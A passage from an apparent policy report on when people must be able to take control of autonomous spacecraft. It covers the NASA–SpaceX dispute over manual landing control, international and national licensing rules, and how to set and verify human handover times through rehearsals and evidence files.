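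SpaceX wants to rely much more on automation, according to Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026). NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's landing approach meets the intent of the manual-control rule. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because neither SpaceX nor Blue Origin has said much about its lander, as The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026) notes.

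NASA's tracking showed a "worsening trend" in the manual control risk, although SpaceX had promised to meet the requirement. According to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), the auditors worried that there might be no concrete solution by the critical design review, when NASA checks whether a design is mature enough to build. In that case, automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make late and expensive changes. The auditors thought this made it more likely that SpaceX would ask for a waiver to stay on schedule. New Space Economy reports that the review had slipped to August 2026.

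Under HEOMD-003, the lander programme could not grant SpaceX a waiver on its own. The head of NASA's exploration directorate would have to endorse it, and the agency's chief engineer, its chiefs of safety and of health, and the director of the Johnson Space Center would have to agree.

Crew Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station, is a precedent. SpaceX first wanted only touchscreens with a few flight commands, while NASA wanted something like joysticks. The Silicon Graybeard credits Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working at SpaceX, with helping broker a compromise that lets astronauts fly the capsule by hand through the touchscreens. NASA also gave Dragon a waiver from the manual control requirement, so the touchscreen controls presumably didn't satisfy all of it. SpaceX had years of experience with the cargo version of Dragon before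 people flew on it, and the auditors note that Starship won't have a comparable record.

The audit made five recommendations, but only two concern crew safety. One is for NASA to review the Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers. The other is for NASA to extend its crew survival analyses, which cover the immediate emergency but not how a stranded crew would stay alive afterwards. NASA agreed to both. These are mild recommendations for a dispute that the auditors thought could end in the loss of a crew, because reviewing the old waiver doesn't oblige NASA to refuse a new one.

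### What the uncrewed landings will test

Both companies must land on the Moon without a crew before astronauts fly. The table shows what NASA required of these tests at the time of the audit.

| Part of the mission | Starship test | Blue Moon test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landing | Required | Required |
| Lift-off from the Moon | Required, but not as far as orbit | Required, into orbit |
| Docking after the ascent | Not required | Not required |
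| Life support and airlock | Not required | Not required |
| Elevator to the surface | Not required | None on this lander, which has a ladder |

The test landers will weigh less than the crewed ones because they lack some of the equipment. This matters for manual control because the same thrusters turn a lighter craft faster. If the crewed lander were 10 percent heavier, with its mass distributed in the same way, its angular acceleration would be about 9 percent lower (1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91). Engineers can correct for that in a simulator, but pilots will be rating the simulated handling of a lander that has not flown in its crewed form.

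The uncrewed landings also can't test whether a pilot on board could take over. They can show that the automation works, which is useful evidence for a company that wants to rely on it.

Simulators therefore have to provide most of the evidence about takeovers, and they may not be ready early enough. The Space Review reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2025 that delays to Starship could leave astronauts without the time or facilities to train properly on the lander's controls. That could make losing the crew during the landing more likely.

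### Since the audit

Shortly before the audit came out, NASA changed Artemis III from the planned first landing to a 2027 test in Earth orbit, and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028. In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* reported that NASA and SpaceX still disagreed about the crew's ability to override automation during descent. Neither appears to have announced a settlement since.

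Artemis III will give the crew little chance to try Starship's controls. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, the astronauts will dock with, but not enter, a Starship that has no crew cabin. They will enter Blue Origin's test lander, but it is a different model from the one designed to carry people to the surface.

In October NASA changed the plans again, so that Starship will meet the crew's Orion capsule in Earth orbit and push it to the Moon. NASA repeated that SpaceX and Blue Origin must each land without a crew first, and that it will certify the landers before astronauts use them. It intends to wait as long as possible before choosing the lander for 2028. If it picks Blue Moon, the dispute with SpaceX won't affect the first crewed landing, but Blue Origin hadn't made its key decisions on manual control by the time of the audit.

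SpaceX's automation has meanwhile passed a difficult test. On 14 November 2026 a Starship returned from 14 orbits of the Earth, and two mechanical arms on its launch tower caught it. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, reports that the booster from the same launch lost engine power too soon on its way back. Its guidance system determined that it was out of position for a catch and steered it towards the sea. NASA already leaves this kind of decision, an abort under time pressure, to machines during launch.

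### Automation or a pilot

The November flight and Dragon's record are both good arguments for full automation. Tribou writes in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* that the capsule has docked with the space station autonomously every time. Lega Nerd notes that onboard software was far less advanced in the Apollo years, so the six manual landings are weaker evidence for manual control today than they seem. The MIT landing simulations showed that manual flying also puts a heavy load on the pilot. NASA acknowledges that extra backup systems add complexity and weight, which can make a spacecraft less safe overall.

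The terrain at the Moon's south pole, where Artemis is due to land, is a good reason to have a pilot. Tribou describes rocks up to 65 feet (20 metres) across and slopes of up to 20 degrees, while NASA allows the landers to tilt by at most 8 degrees after touchdown. Two uncrewed Intuitive Machines landers tipped over in 2024 and 2025, though they were much smaller and cheaper than Starship. Starship is 171 feet (52 metres) tall, over seven times the height of the Apollo lander, and NASA has no way to rescue a crew from the surface. The preferred backup for software failures under HEOMD-003 is a different kind of system, and independent manual control could also fill that role.

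A partial takeover, in which the pilot chooses the landing site and the computer flies there, would combine the two. It would not meet the manual control rule by itself, because the computer would still determine the path. SpaceX could, however, offer it as the normal way to intervene and keep direct control as a backup.

How much the backup is worth depends on how often the automation fails and how often pilots take over needlessly. Assume, purely for illustration, that pilots could save half of the landings in which the automation fails. Assume also that they take over without need in 1 landing in 20, and that 2 percent of those takeovers end in a crash. Manual control then makes landings safer if the automation's failure rate f satisfies

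0.5 × f > 0.05 × 0.02

or f > 0.002, which is one failure in 500 landings. If the automation is more reliable than that, the pilot does more harm than good.

It would take about 1,500 consecutive successful landings to show by flights alone that a lander is that reliable, at the 95 percent confidence used earlier for neural networks. Starship will probably have made one lunar landing when NASA has to decide. Simulations and ground tests can add a lot of evidence, but mostly about failures that engineers have thought of. The case for a waiver would be much stronger after a long run of cargo landings. Dragon was in roughly that position when it received its waiver.

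## What space licences require today

NASA can refuse to fly its astronauts on a lander they can't steer, but its human-rating certification doesn't cover private missions. These need authorization, a state's permission for a space activity, which is usually a licence with conditions. Those conditions determine whether a company must ensure that a person can take control.

### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

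Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what both their agencies and their companies do in space. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies as well.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to provide "continuing supervision" but doesn't define "continuing", so it's unclear whether somebody has to be able to step in at any moment, or how quickly. Under Article VIII, a state keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the objects it registers, but this is legal authority, which applies even to a dead satellite that nobody can command.

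Governments mostly treat supervision as oversight of the operator. In 2013 the UN General Assembly recommended supervising through inspections or reporting requirements, backed by the power to suspend or revoke an authorization. Under this approach, a regulator can supervise a satellite that no person is watching, which fits Eurasia Review's argument that supervision cannot mean constant human control. But revoking a licence doesn't stop a satellite. A regulator's order to stop works only if the operator can still send the satellite a command, so supervision arguably requires at least that ability.

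Legal commentators worry more about who gave the software its authority. The National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) argues that the law doesn't clearly determine this, or the limits of that authority. Its claim that operators can't easily update or override AI systems after launch is too pessimistic, since InnoCube's team uploaded its neural network to a satellite already in orbit and could change the safety limits from the ground. The article is more convincing about divided responsibility, because one company may build the satellite, another may write its software and a third may operate it, each in a different country.

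Human control has a clearer place in other areas of law. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a working group's study of AI in space, covers "meaningful human control" under the law on weapons and human oversight under UNESCO's guidelines on AI ethics. It also discusses setting up a working group on AI governance in space.

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which negotiated the treaty, would be the obvious body to do such work, but it decides by consensus, which makes new binding rules slow and difficult to adopt. Its 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities, adopted in 2019, are voluntary. They recommend that states supervise national activities and that operators check for possible collisions during controlled flight, but they set no standard for taking over from an autonomous function.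 The committee has produced no binding rules on AI.

### Liability for a failed handover

The 1972 Liability Convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, whether or not anyone was at fault. The state must pay for damage to another state's spacecraft in space only if the damage was its fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. The convention doesn't define fault, and no international court has decided a case about a collision in orbit.

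Having no way to take over from the software could be evidence of fault. Suppose a satellite's avoidance software fails 13 hours before a collision, and the operator notices but cannot override it. The state whose satellite was hit could argue that a careful operator would have kept an override, citing NASA's recommendation that operators be able to pause automatic manoeuvres. The other side could reply that the recommendation isn't binding and that automation avoids more collisions than people do. Taking over can also create fault, for example if a controller stops a correct manoeuvre. Operators therefore have a legal reason to record what the software did, what the controllers knew and when they acted.

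States can claim compensation only for damage. An operator that spends fuel and staff time avoiding someone else's satellite gets no automatic compensation if there is no collision, according to Libnanews' *SpaceX* (2026).

### Launch and re-entry in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries, mainly to protect people who are not on board. Its Part 450 rules cover "flight abort", which means ending a dangerous flight in a controlled way, for example by destroying the rocket. Under the FAA's definition, the system that does this may include a human but doesn't have to.

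For the most dangerous phases, in which a failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, the parts of the abort system must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, so operators also rely on design standards and analysis.

The rules also require operators to allow for the delay between a flight breaking an abort rule and the abort system activating. This is close to a requirement on handover time, and it favours automation because a human reacts more slowly and so needs a wider safety zone. Suppose the point where a failing rocket would hit the ground is moving at 2 kilometres per second. It travels 10 kilometres if a safety officer takes 5 seconds to react, but 1 kilometre if a computer takes half a second. SpaceX has used automatic flight termination on its Falcon 9 rocket since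 2017.

The FAA requires operators to set shift limits and minimum rest periods for people in safety-critical jobs, and to make sure these people are qualified.

The FAA's re-entry rules now rely less on human command. The older rules for reusable vehicles required the operator of an orbiting vehicle to check its critical systems and then send a command enabling re-entry. The vehicle could not normally start re-entry without that command. Part 450 allows either the operator or an on-board system to do the check. This makes sense if the on-board check is faster and better informed, but it removes a point at which somebody had to look at the data before an irreversible step.

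The FAA has much less power to protect people on board than to protect the public. Congress has barred it from regulating the safety of those on board until 1 January 2028, except in response to deaths, serious injuries or events that posed a high risk of them. Crews must train for their roles in normal and abnormal conditions, but mainly so that the vehicle doesn't harm the public. The rules don't require a vehicle to have a crew. Blue Origin's New Shepard has flown paying passengers to the edge of space without a pilot, and the FAA could not simply have required manual controls to protect them.

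These rules may soon change. SatNews' *DOT Proposes Five FAA Rule Changes to Streamline Part 450 Commercial Launch* (2026) reports that the US Transportation Department proposed the changes in October.

### What the FCC asks of satellites in orbit

The FAA doesn't supervise what a satellite does between launch and re-entry. The closest thing to a general operating licence is the FCC's radio licence, which the agency has also used for two decades to impose rules on space debris. In July 2026 the FCC issued *Space Modernization for the 21st Century*, an order that replaces its satellite rules, Part 25, with a new Part 100. A later notice will set the effective date. Most of the new operating rules come from Part 25 with little or no change, so operators face similar duties in the meantime.

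One of these rules requires every satellite to be able to stop transmitting, so that it can't jam others indefinitely. It doesn't require human control, because it accepts "battery life, timing devices, ground command, etc." as ways to do this. A satellite that nobody can command complies if its battery eventually runs out. Even when a ground command silences the radio, the satellite may be free to keep manoeuvring.

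The most relevant new rule requires operators to name a contact for collision avoidance who is available around the clock and is "authorized and capable of making operational decisions". NASA, SpaceX and other operators had asked for this. The rule addresses the kind of lapse that left ESA to act alone when it moved its Aeolus satellite in 2019.

The rule sets no deadline for the contact's decision to reach the satellite. If an operator has one ground station and gaps of up to 10 hours between passes, a contact who answers the phone within a minute and decides within five may still have to wait 10 hours to send the command. The list of contacts can also be out of date, because operators have 10 days to report a change. The FCC proposed 48 hours but dropped the idea after operators objected that the two days could fall on a weekend or holiday.

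Several other rules affect a handover indirectly:

- Operators that receive a warning of a close approach must take all possible steps to assess and reduce the risk. The rule applies equally to a person and to software, and it has no deadline.
- They must share their satellites' predicted paths, including planned manoeuvres. The FCC encourages updates every 8 hours in low orbit, and also encourages operators to report satellites that can't manoeuvre.
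- Twice a year, operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit must report the number of close approaches, how many led to action, and how many satellites they retired or lost to re-entry. They don't have to report how often people overrode the software or how long that took.
- An operator whose licence the FCC terminates must keep control of its satellites until they have left orbit.

The last rule comes closest to a lasting duty of control. But the order doesn't define "control" for a satellite that steers itself, and a company that has lost its licence may also be unable to pay its controllers.

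The FCC relies mostly on applicants' own certification that they meet the conditions, and it presumes that a compliant application is in the public interest. This speeds up licensing and lets staff concentrate on unusual requests. One commenter suggested periodic checks of certifications after licensing, but the FCC decided that these would create unnecessary work. It will look harder at applicants with a history of anomalies or rule-breaking, but this helps only after something has gone wrong.

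### A stricter rule for two radio bands

The same order contains something close to a full handover requirement, but only for small data satellites that share two radio bands with US government weather satellites. Each must switch off its transmitter automatically if it receives no valid signal from its ground station for 72 hours in a row, and must be able to shut down at once when the ground station commands it. The operator must have a contact who can be reached 24 hours a day.

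In the band shared with the military, the operator must also be able to move its satellites to another frequency within 125 minutes of a request. The limit probably reflects how often a satellite comes within reach of a ground station, since 125 minutes is a little longer than one low orbit, and under the rule the operator should aim for 90 minutes once it has ground stations outside the Americas. The operator must demonstrate the change to the military and repeat the demonstration once a year if asked. If it fails, the FCC must add conditions to its licence, which can include requiring it to stop the interfering transmissions immediately.

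The rule specifies who must be able to act, sets a response time that fits the orbit, and requires a live test. It covers only radio interference, where the operator can safely switch off the transmitter, whereas switching off collision avoidance might cause harm. The rule is still good evidence that a regulator can write a response time into a satellite rule and check it in orbit.

### Starmind and its backup radio

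The FCC's largest recent decision shows how a licence can affect a handover without mentioning one. On 25 November 2026 the FCC gave SpaceX permission for Starmind, a constellation of up to a million satellites that would process data in orbit. *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* (Jewett, 2026) calls the approval sweeping, while Libnanews stresses that it is partial and that a million satellites is the maximum.

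Starmind satellites will normally communicate by laser, through each other and through the Starlink network, so SpaceX needed radio permission mainly as a backup. The FCC notice on the application lists 18.3–19.3 gigahertz for signals from the satellites and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz for signals to them. SpaceX said in its filing that it would use these frequencies to control a satellite safely when the laser links have a problem, and that normally no satellites would transmit by radio.

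SpaceX applied to use the backup on a "non-interference, unprotected" basis, meaning it must not disturb other users and can't demand protection if they disturb it. According to Libnanews, the FCC's decision requires SpaceX to stop transmissions that cause documented harmful interference until it has solved the problem. If a satellite loses its lasers and its radio interferes with another network, controllers trying to take over may have to give up the only link they can use to recover it. SpaceX warned in its filing that restrictions beyond the normal rules could lead to the loss of satellites.

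The conflict should be rare, because few satellites will need the radio at once. If one satellite in 10,000 had a laser fault at any given time, a full constellation would have about 100 using the backup radio. A faulty software update, or a failure in the Starlink satellites that carry Starmind's traffic, could cut off far more. The risk of interference would grow with the number of satellites using the backup.

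Several other conditions matter for control:

- The licence sets deadlines for deployment. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), the first satellite must be in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the rest by 2040.
- The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for satellites below 600 kilometres. For higher ones, SpaceX must submit a final plan and get a modified licence before launching them. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives the planned altitudes as about 500 to 1,000 kilometres.
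- SpaceX must report close approaches and re-entries every six months.

The split at 600 kilometres is sensible because a satellite that nobody can control stays in orbit much longer at higher altitudes, where there is less air to slow it down. But the reported conditions don't include a time limit within which a person must be able to take control, or a minimum number of controllers.

People could not approve each manoeuvre on this scale. At Starlink's current rate per satellite, a million satellites would make about 40 million manoeuvres a year, or more than one every second. The actual rate will depend on their altitude and how many other satellites are there. People could supervise such a fleet only through its software, with the power to pause groups of satellites. It is unclear from the reported conditions whether SpaceX must keep that power.

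### Missions without a clear regulator

Some private missions, such as repairing satellites or working on the Moon, don't clearly fall under any US agency's authority. The Office of Space Commerce, part of the US Commerce Department, has proposed a voluntary certification for them, following a presidential order of August 2025. Mondaq's *Ground Control To Major Reform* (2026) reports that the office issued a "call for interest" in the certificates in summer 2026. The FCC says it will include the certificates in its licences where it can, but there is still no binding regime for these missions.

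Such missions still need a radio licence, and Part 100 creates a category for spacecraft whose orbit changes are hard to predict. The National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 5)* explains that the applicant describes a range of altitudes and inclinations, and the spacecraft may then move within it without further approval. Planners can similarly let a machine act within limits set in advance, but the licence restricts where the spacecraft may go rather than what it may do when something fails.

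Applicants that plan to approach another spacecraft must also have its operator's consent, share their planned path and describe the risk of collision and debris. These application rules don't require applicants to say whether either operator can order the approaching craft to hold or back away. NASA requires this ability when an uncrewed craft approaches its astronauts.

### France, the United Kingdom and the EU

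French law is more direct. France's technical regulation on space operations requires a satellite system to let its operator receive information about the satellite's condition and send it commands throughout the operation. The rule bars operators from launching a satellite with no means of command, but it can't be intended to require uninterrupted radio contact, which a satellite in low orbit would rarely achieve. A June 2024 revision added more detailed rules on subjects such as collision avoidance, large constellations, servicing in orbit and cybersecurity.

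In France, operators submit this evidence in a technical file, which the French space agency, CNES, checks before the government grants the authorization. The check lets engineers examine the command link and the operating procedures. Operators must be able to send commands, but there is no general limit on how quickly a person must react. An operator that has contact with its spacecraft every 90 minutes and one that has contact every 10 hours can both have this capability.

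In the United Kingdom, the Civil Aviation Authority issues orbital operator licences under the Space Industry Act 2018. The Outer Space Act 1986 still covers some activities that British operators carry out from abroad. The authority assesses each application individually and considers how the operator will run the mission and avoid collisions. The 1986 Act also lets the government direct an operator to end an activity or dispose of a space object. An operator can comply only if its commands still reach the spacecraft and it can take control. Neither act sets a general limit on how long a takeover may take.

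The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025 to replace differing national rules with common ones on safety, resilience and environmental impact. The Act would also apply to foreign operators that provide services in the EU, and would require operators to use a collision avoidance service. Most of it would apply from 2030. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a text, so European licences still depend on national law.

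### Japan's licence to control a satellite

Japan's Space Activities Act, passed in 2016, requires a licence for anyone who controls a spacecraft from a facility in Japan. The act defines control as using ground radio equipment to determine a spacecraft's position, attitude and condition, and to adjust them. Applicants must submit a control plan that covers collision avoidance and the end of the mission, and show they can carry it out. If an accident leaves a spacecraft uncontrollable with little hope of recovery, the operator must promptly notify the government and help locate the spacecraft.

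Japan's licence is the easiest to connect with a handover, because a company with no means of command would have little to put in its plan. However, the act doesn't set a response time. It also fits autonomous craft awkwardly, because the licence depends on a ground facility that does less as the satellite decides more for itself.

### Why the EU AI Act mostly misses spacecraft

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most explicit human-oversight rule of any law described here, but it covers spacecraft only marginally. Under Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

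These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the act defines through two lists. The first covers products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as machinery, cars and aircraft, but not spacecraft. The second covers uses such as recruitment, policing and parts of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry includes digital infrastructure, but the act's introduction ties that term to a category in another EU law, which lists space as a separate sector. An AI controller for an Earth observation satellite would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

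A communications satellite is a harder case, because the digital category includes public communications networks. If AI served as a safety component in running such a network, a regulator could argue that Article 14 applies, but the duty would concern the network's safe operation and might not cover collision avoidance. The act also exempts systems used only for military or defence purposes and those developed solely for scientific research, which excludes many spacecraft. A stop button would not help during a Mars landing, because the signal takes longer than the descent.

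### The rules compared

The table uses "no general figure" where a regime has no overall time limit for a person to take control.

| Regime | Who must be able to command | How soon | On what evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA, launch | A person or an automatic system must be able to end a dangerous flight | Within safety limits that allow for the delay | Reliability analysis and tests |
| FAA, re-entry | Nobody in particular; the operator or an on-board system checks the vehicle | Before re-entry starts | Conditions set before the flight |
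| FCC, satellites in general | Nobody in particular; a battery or timer may end transmissions | No general figure; a contact must be reachable at all times | Mostly the operator's certification |
| FCC, two bands shared with weather satellites | The operator's ground station | At once for a shutdown; 125 minutes for a frequency change in the military band | Demonstrations to the military in its band |
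| FCC, Starmind | SpaceX, by laser with a radio backup | No figure reported | Debris plan and half-yearly reports |
| US, novel missions | No binding rule beyond the FCC's and FAA's | None | Voluntary certificate |
| France | The operator, throughout the operation | No general figure | Technical file checked by CNES |
| United Kingdom | The operator, in effect, so that it can follow government directions | No general figure | Individual assessment |
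| EU Space Act | Not yet law | Not yet law | Not yet law |
| Japan | The licence holder, from its ground facility | No general figure | Control plan and proof of ability |
| EU AI Act | The people overseeing a high-risk system, which most spacecraft are not | No general figure | Assessment of the AI system |

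## Writing a handover requirement into an authorization

Few licensing rules set a time within which a person must be able to take control of a spacecraft. Regulators who want to add one have three main options. They can require that every operator have a fixed minimum time to take over, let each applicant declare and prove a time for each autonomous function, or limit the harm a mission may do and prescribe no handover.

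### A fixed minimum time

If every licence gave operators at least 24 hours to take over when an autonomous function runs into a problem, the licensing agency could check compliance by looking at how long each spacecraft can hold safe mode. Enforcement would also be simple, because a flight log showing only 20 hours would prove a breach.

However, no single figure fits all spacecraft, as the docking example showed. A 24-hour rule would ban docking, and a 60-second rule would make no difference to most satellites. Regulators could set a separate figure for each phase of flight, but companies would argue about where each phase begins and ends.

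Companies could also comply without giving operators any more useful time. If the required time is counted from the alert, a satellite can send one at the slightest irregularity, days before anybody needs to act. Operators would learn to ignore these alerts. Counting from the fault and limiting false alarms would make this harder.

### A declared time

Under a declared-time rule, the applicant lists the autonomous functions that could do serious harm. For each one, it states the available and required times and shows how it arrived at them. An applicant might declare a required time of 43 seconds for a docking craft or 26 hours for a satellite, as in the examples above, and either craft could get a licence. The rule would turn the ground response time, which is now a design choice, into a legal commitment.

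The required time a company declares is fairly hard to manipulate. A company that overstates it has to build a spacecraft that can survive longer without help, and one that understates it risks failing its rehearsals. Overstating the available time is easier to get away with, since the fault may never occur in flight. A company can also leave a fault off the list, or let only its best controllers take part in the rehearsals.

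To check compliance, the agency therefore needs engineers who can find what is missing from the list and who attend some rehearsals unannounced. If the company misses the numbers it set, the agency can withdraw permission for the function concerned and leave the rest of the licence in place. That works for a function such as choosing what to photograph, but switching off automatic collision avoidance could be worse than leaving it on.

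### A safety outcome

An outcome rule sets a limit on harm and lets engineers decide how to meet it. Space agencies already use such limits for debris. NASA's standard, for example, requires a spacecraft in low orbit to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a large object during its time there. Under such a rule, a company could give all collision avoidance to software if the software did it better than people.

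Nobody can check such a small risk by watching one satellite, so the agency has to check a calculation. Suppose a satellite would have a 1 percent risk of collision without avoidance and 0.01 percent with avoidance that works. If the software fails with probability q, the total risk is

0.01 × q + 0.0001 × (1 − q)

which stays below 1 in 1,000 as long as q is less than about 9 percent. The satellite's licence then depends on a failure rate that the company may only have estimated. An optimistic estimate will probably come to light only after a collision, when a company with a single satellite may have no money left to pay for the damage.

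A declared time is probably the best choice for most functions. A fixed time suits simple commands, such as switching off a transmitter, and an outcome limit suits functions for which a handover can't help.

### The rule for cars that keep their lane

Regulators have combined all three approaches for cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long stretches. The driver may activate it only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 kilometres per hour, which rose to 130 in January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a list of amendments updated since, four supplements adopted up to June 2025 dealt with other matters, such as data records and lane changes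 by heavy vehicles.

When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", which tells the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. It must make the warning stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. It then slows to a stop, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second. At 130 kilometres per hour, or 36.1 metres per second, the car covers

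36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 524 metres

in about 19 seconds before it comes to rest. If it knows that it is approaching the end of the stretch it can handle, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point.

Ten seconds is close to the 99th-percentile takeover time estimated earlier for the slowest group of drivers, so nearly all drivers would make a first input in time.

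The car must also check that the driver is available, which requires at least two signs, such as blinking or using the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Built-in screens must stop showing anything unrelated to driving when the transition demand starts. Control rooms could easily adopt both ideas, for example by asking the on-call engineer to confirm they are available before a risky manoeuvre and by hiding information about other satellites when an urgent alert arrives.

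The regulation fixes the 10 seconds, but the manufacturer declares the highest speed at which its system works and has to demonstrate the system's safety to an independent testing service. The regulation also requires that the system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If only braking at 5 metres per second squared or harder would prevent a collision, there is no time for a handover, so the car acts by itself.

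The comparison with space fails in several ways:

- A car can nearly always stop, so a driver who misses the warning is usually still safe. A lander above the Moon has no equivalent.
- The driver is in the car and has only one car to look after. A satellite controller may have hundreds of spacecraft and no contact with the one that needs help.
- Manufacturers build many cars of an approved type and can test them on a track. Some spacecraft are the only one of their kind, and engineers can't reproduce all the conditions of a flight on the ground.
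- Ten seconds would be too short for nearly any controller on Earth.

Regulators could still copy the gradual increase in speed by approving an autonomous function for easily reversible actions first. They could also require every spacecraft to have a planned response for when nobody answers a warning.

### What the evidence file contains

A declared handover time needs evidence that an agency can check before launch and again in flight. Eurasia Review proposes a common evidence requirement for autonomous functions with serious consequences. A mission would declare which decisions the spacecraft may make by itself, how that permission expires or shrinks when the facts behind it no longer hold, how engineers test exceptions, and what record the spacecraft will send back. To judge handovers, an agency would also need their times and staffing.

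The table outlines a file for a hypothetical satellite that inspects a dead one from 200 metres away. The required time comes from the earlier example of a satellite in low Earth orbit.

| Entry | What the applicant might declare |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions left to the machine | Holding its distance, and retreating to 5 kilometres if its sensors disagree |
| Limits | No closer than 150 metres; no use of the fuel reserved for leaving orbit; permission to stay nearby lapses after 7 days unless controllers renew it |
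| Available time | 80 hours after a retreat, before the satellite could drift back |
| Required time | 26 hours, plus 13 of margin and 24 in case a ground station fails |
| Staff | One controller on duty and one on call, each with at most 20 satellites |
| Test results | All rehearsals, including failures, and tests of the retreat with faulty sensors |
| Logs | Each autonomous action with its sensor data and software version, and each alert with the operator's response |
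| What reopens the licence | Relevant software changes, fewer staff, a lost thruster or ground station, or a takeover slower than declared |

The required time and its allowances add up to 63 hours, so the handover is feasible. Only about 6 of the 26 hours depend on how people perform. The other 20 are waits for contact windows, which the agency can check against the orbit and the list of ground stations.

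The authorization file should cover staffing, because a company that launches more satellites without adding controllers can slow down its takeovers. Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit* borrows the term "fan out" from robotics for the number of autonomous machines that one person can supervise. An operator who flies ten camera drones has a fan-out of one to ten. If each controller supervised 20 satellites in the rehearsals, the licence should require new rehearsals before a controller supervises 200.

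The file should also show that no autonomous function can cut the link through which people take control. Wall (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*, reports that Starfish Space lost its Otter 24C satellite this way. The company launched the satellite on 1 October 2026 to inspect up to four dead objects for NASA. While controllers were still checking it out, an error in its fault protection turned off the radio and prevented them from restoring contact. The company declared the satellite unrecoverable on 3 November. A ground test in which controllers had to regain contact after every automatic fault response might have exposed the error.

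### When an update reopens the licence

A satellite can change substantially after it is licensed, because operators can replace its software in orbit. Regulation No. 157 requires carmakers to give the software relevant to an approval an identification number, and to change that number when a modification requires a new or extended approval. Space agencies could use the same system, so that investigators know which version was flying and whether anyone had tested it.

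Repeating every test after every update would be impractical. A company that updates its satellites every two weeks and had to run 59 rehearsals each time would need more than four a day. It makes more sense to repeat only what the update affects:

- If the update changes how the satellite compresses images, the company just notifies the agency.
- If it changes when the software detects a fault or raises an alert, the company repeats the simulator tests for detection.
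- If it changes what controllers see or have to do, the company repeats the rehearsals with people.
- If it gives the machine new decisions to make, the company applies for a change to the licence.

Companies would have a reason to describe every change as minor, so the agency would need to inspect a sample of the updates. It should also let operators install urgent security fixes first and test them fully afterwards. Otherwise the licence could leave a spacecraft with a known weakness for weeks.

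### How many rehearsals are enough

The calculation used earlier for tests of neural networks also applies to rehearsals. To show with 95 percent confidence that a team succeeds at least 95 percent of the time, the number n of successes in a row has to satisfy

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 rehearsals. Showing 99 percent takes 299. Each failure raises the number:

| Failures allowed | Rehearsals to show 95 percent success | Rehearsals to show 99 percent success |
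| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The slowest of the 59 runs also provides a time to declare. With 95 percent confidence, no more than one takeover in 20 would take longer. Unlike the earlier estimates from driving studies, this one does not assume a shape for the distribution of takeover times.

Under the strictest version of the test, which allows no failures, a team that succeeds 99 percent of the time has only a 55 percent chance of passing a 59-rehearsal test. If the agency allows one failure in 93 rehearsals, the team's chance of passing rises to 76 percent, and the standard of proof stays the same. Agencies should therefore let applicants choose a longer test that allows some failures, as long as they choose before the rehearsals start.

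The company has to choose beforehand which rehearsals will count, because any team can eventually produce a perfect series if it keeps rehearsing. A team that succeeds 95 percent of the time, just short of what the test should show, will need about 390 rehearsals on average to get 59 successes in a row. If the company submits only those 59, the team will look more reliable than it is. The agency can prevent this by requiring companies to register each series in advance and report every run.

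The numbers also hold only if the rehearsals resemble each other and the real event. Fifty-nine rehearsals of a stuck thruster don't show whether operators can handle a dead battery, and testing ten faults separately would take 590 rehearsals. Companies could instead pick faults at random, weighted by likelihood, but the result would then apply only to the mix as a whole and could hide a rare fault that operators always fail to handle.

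The more often people will need to take over, the more proof an agency should demand. If a satellite has a 10 percent chance each year of a fault that will destroy it unless a person steps in, a 95 percent takeover success rate leaves a 2.5 percent risk of losing it this way over five years, and a 99 percent rate leaves 0.5 percent. A fleet of 1,000 such satellites would lose about five a year at the 95 percent rate and one a year at the 99 percent rate. Larger fleets therefore need stronger proof, but they also collect it faster. This fleet would have about 100 real takeovers a year, so it would pass 299 in three years.

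### Proposals for reform

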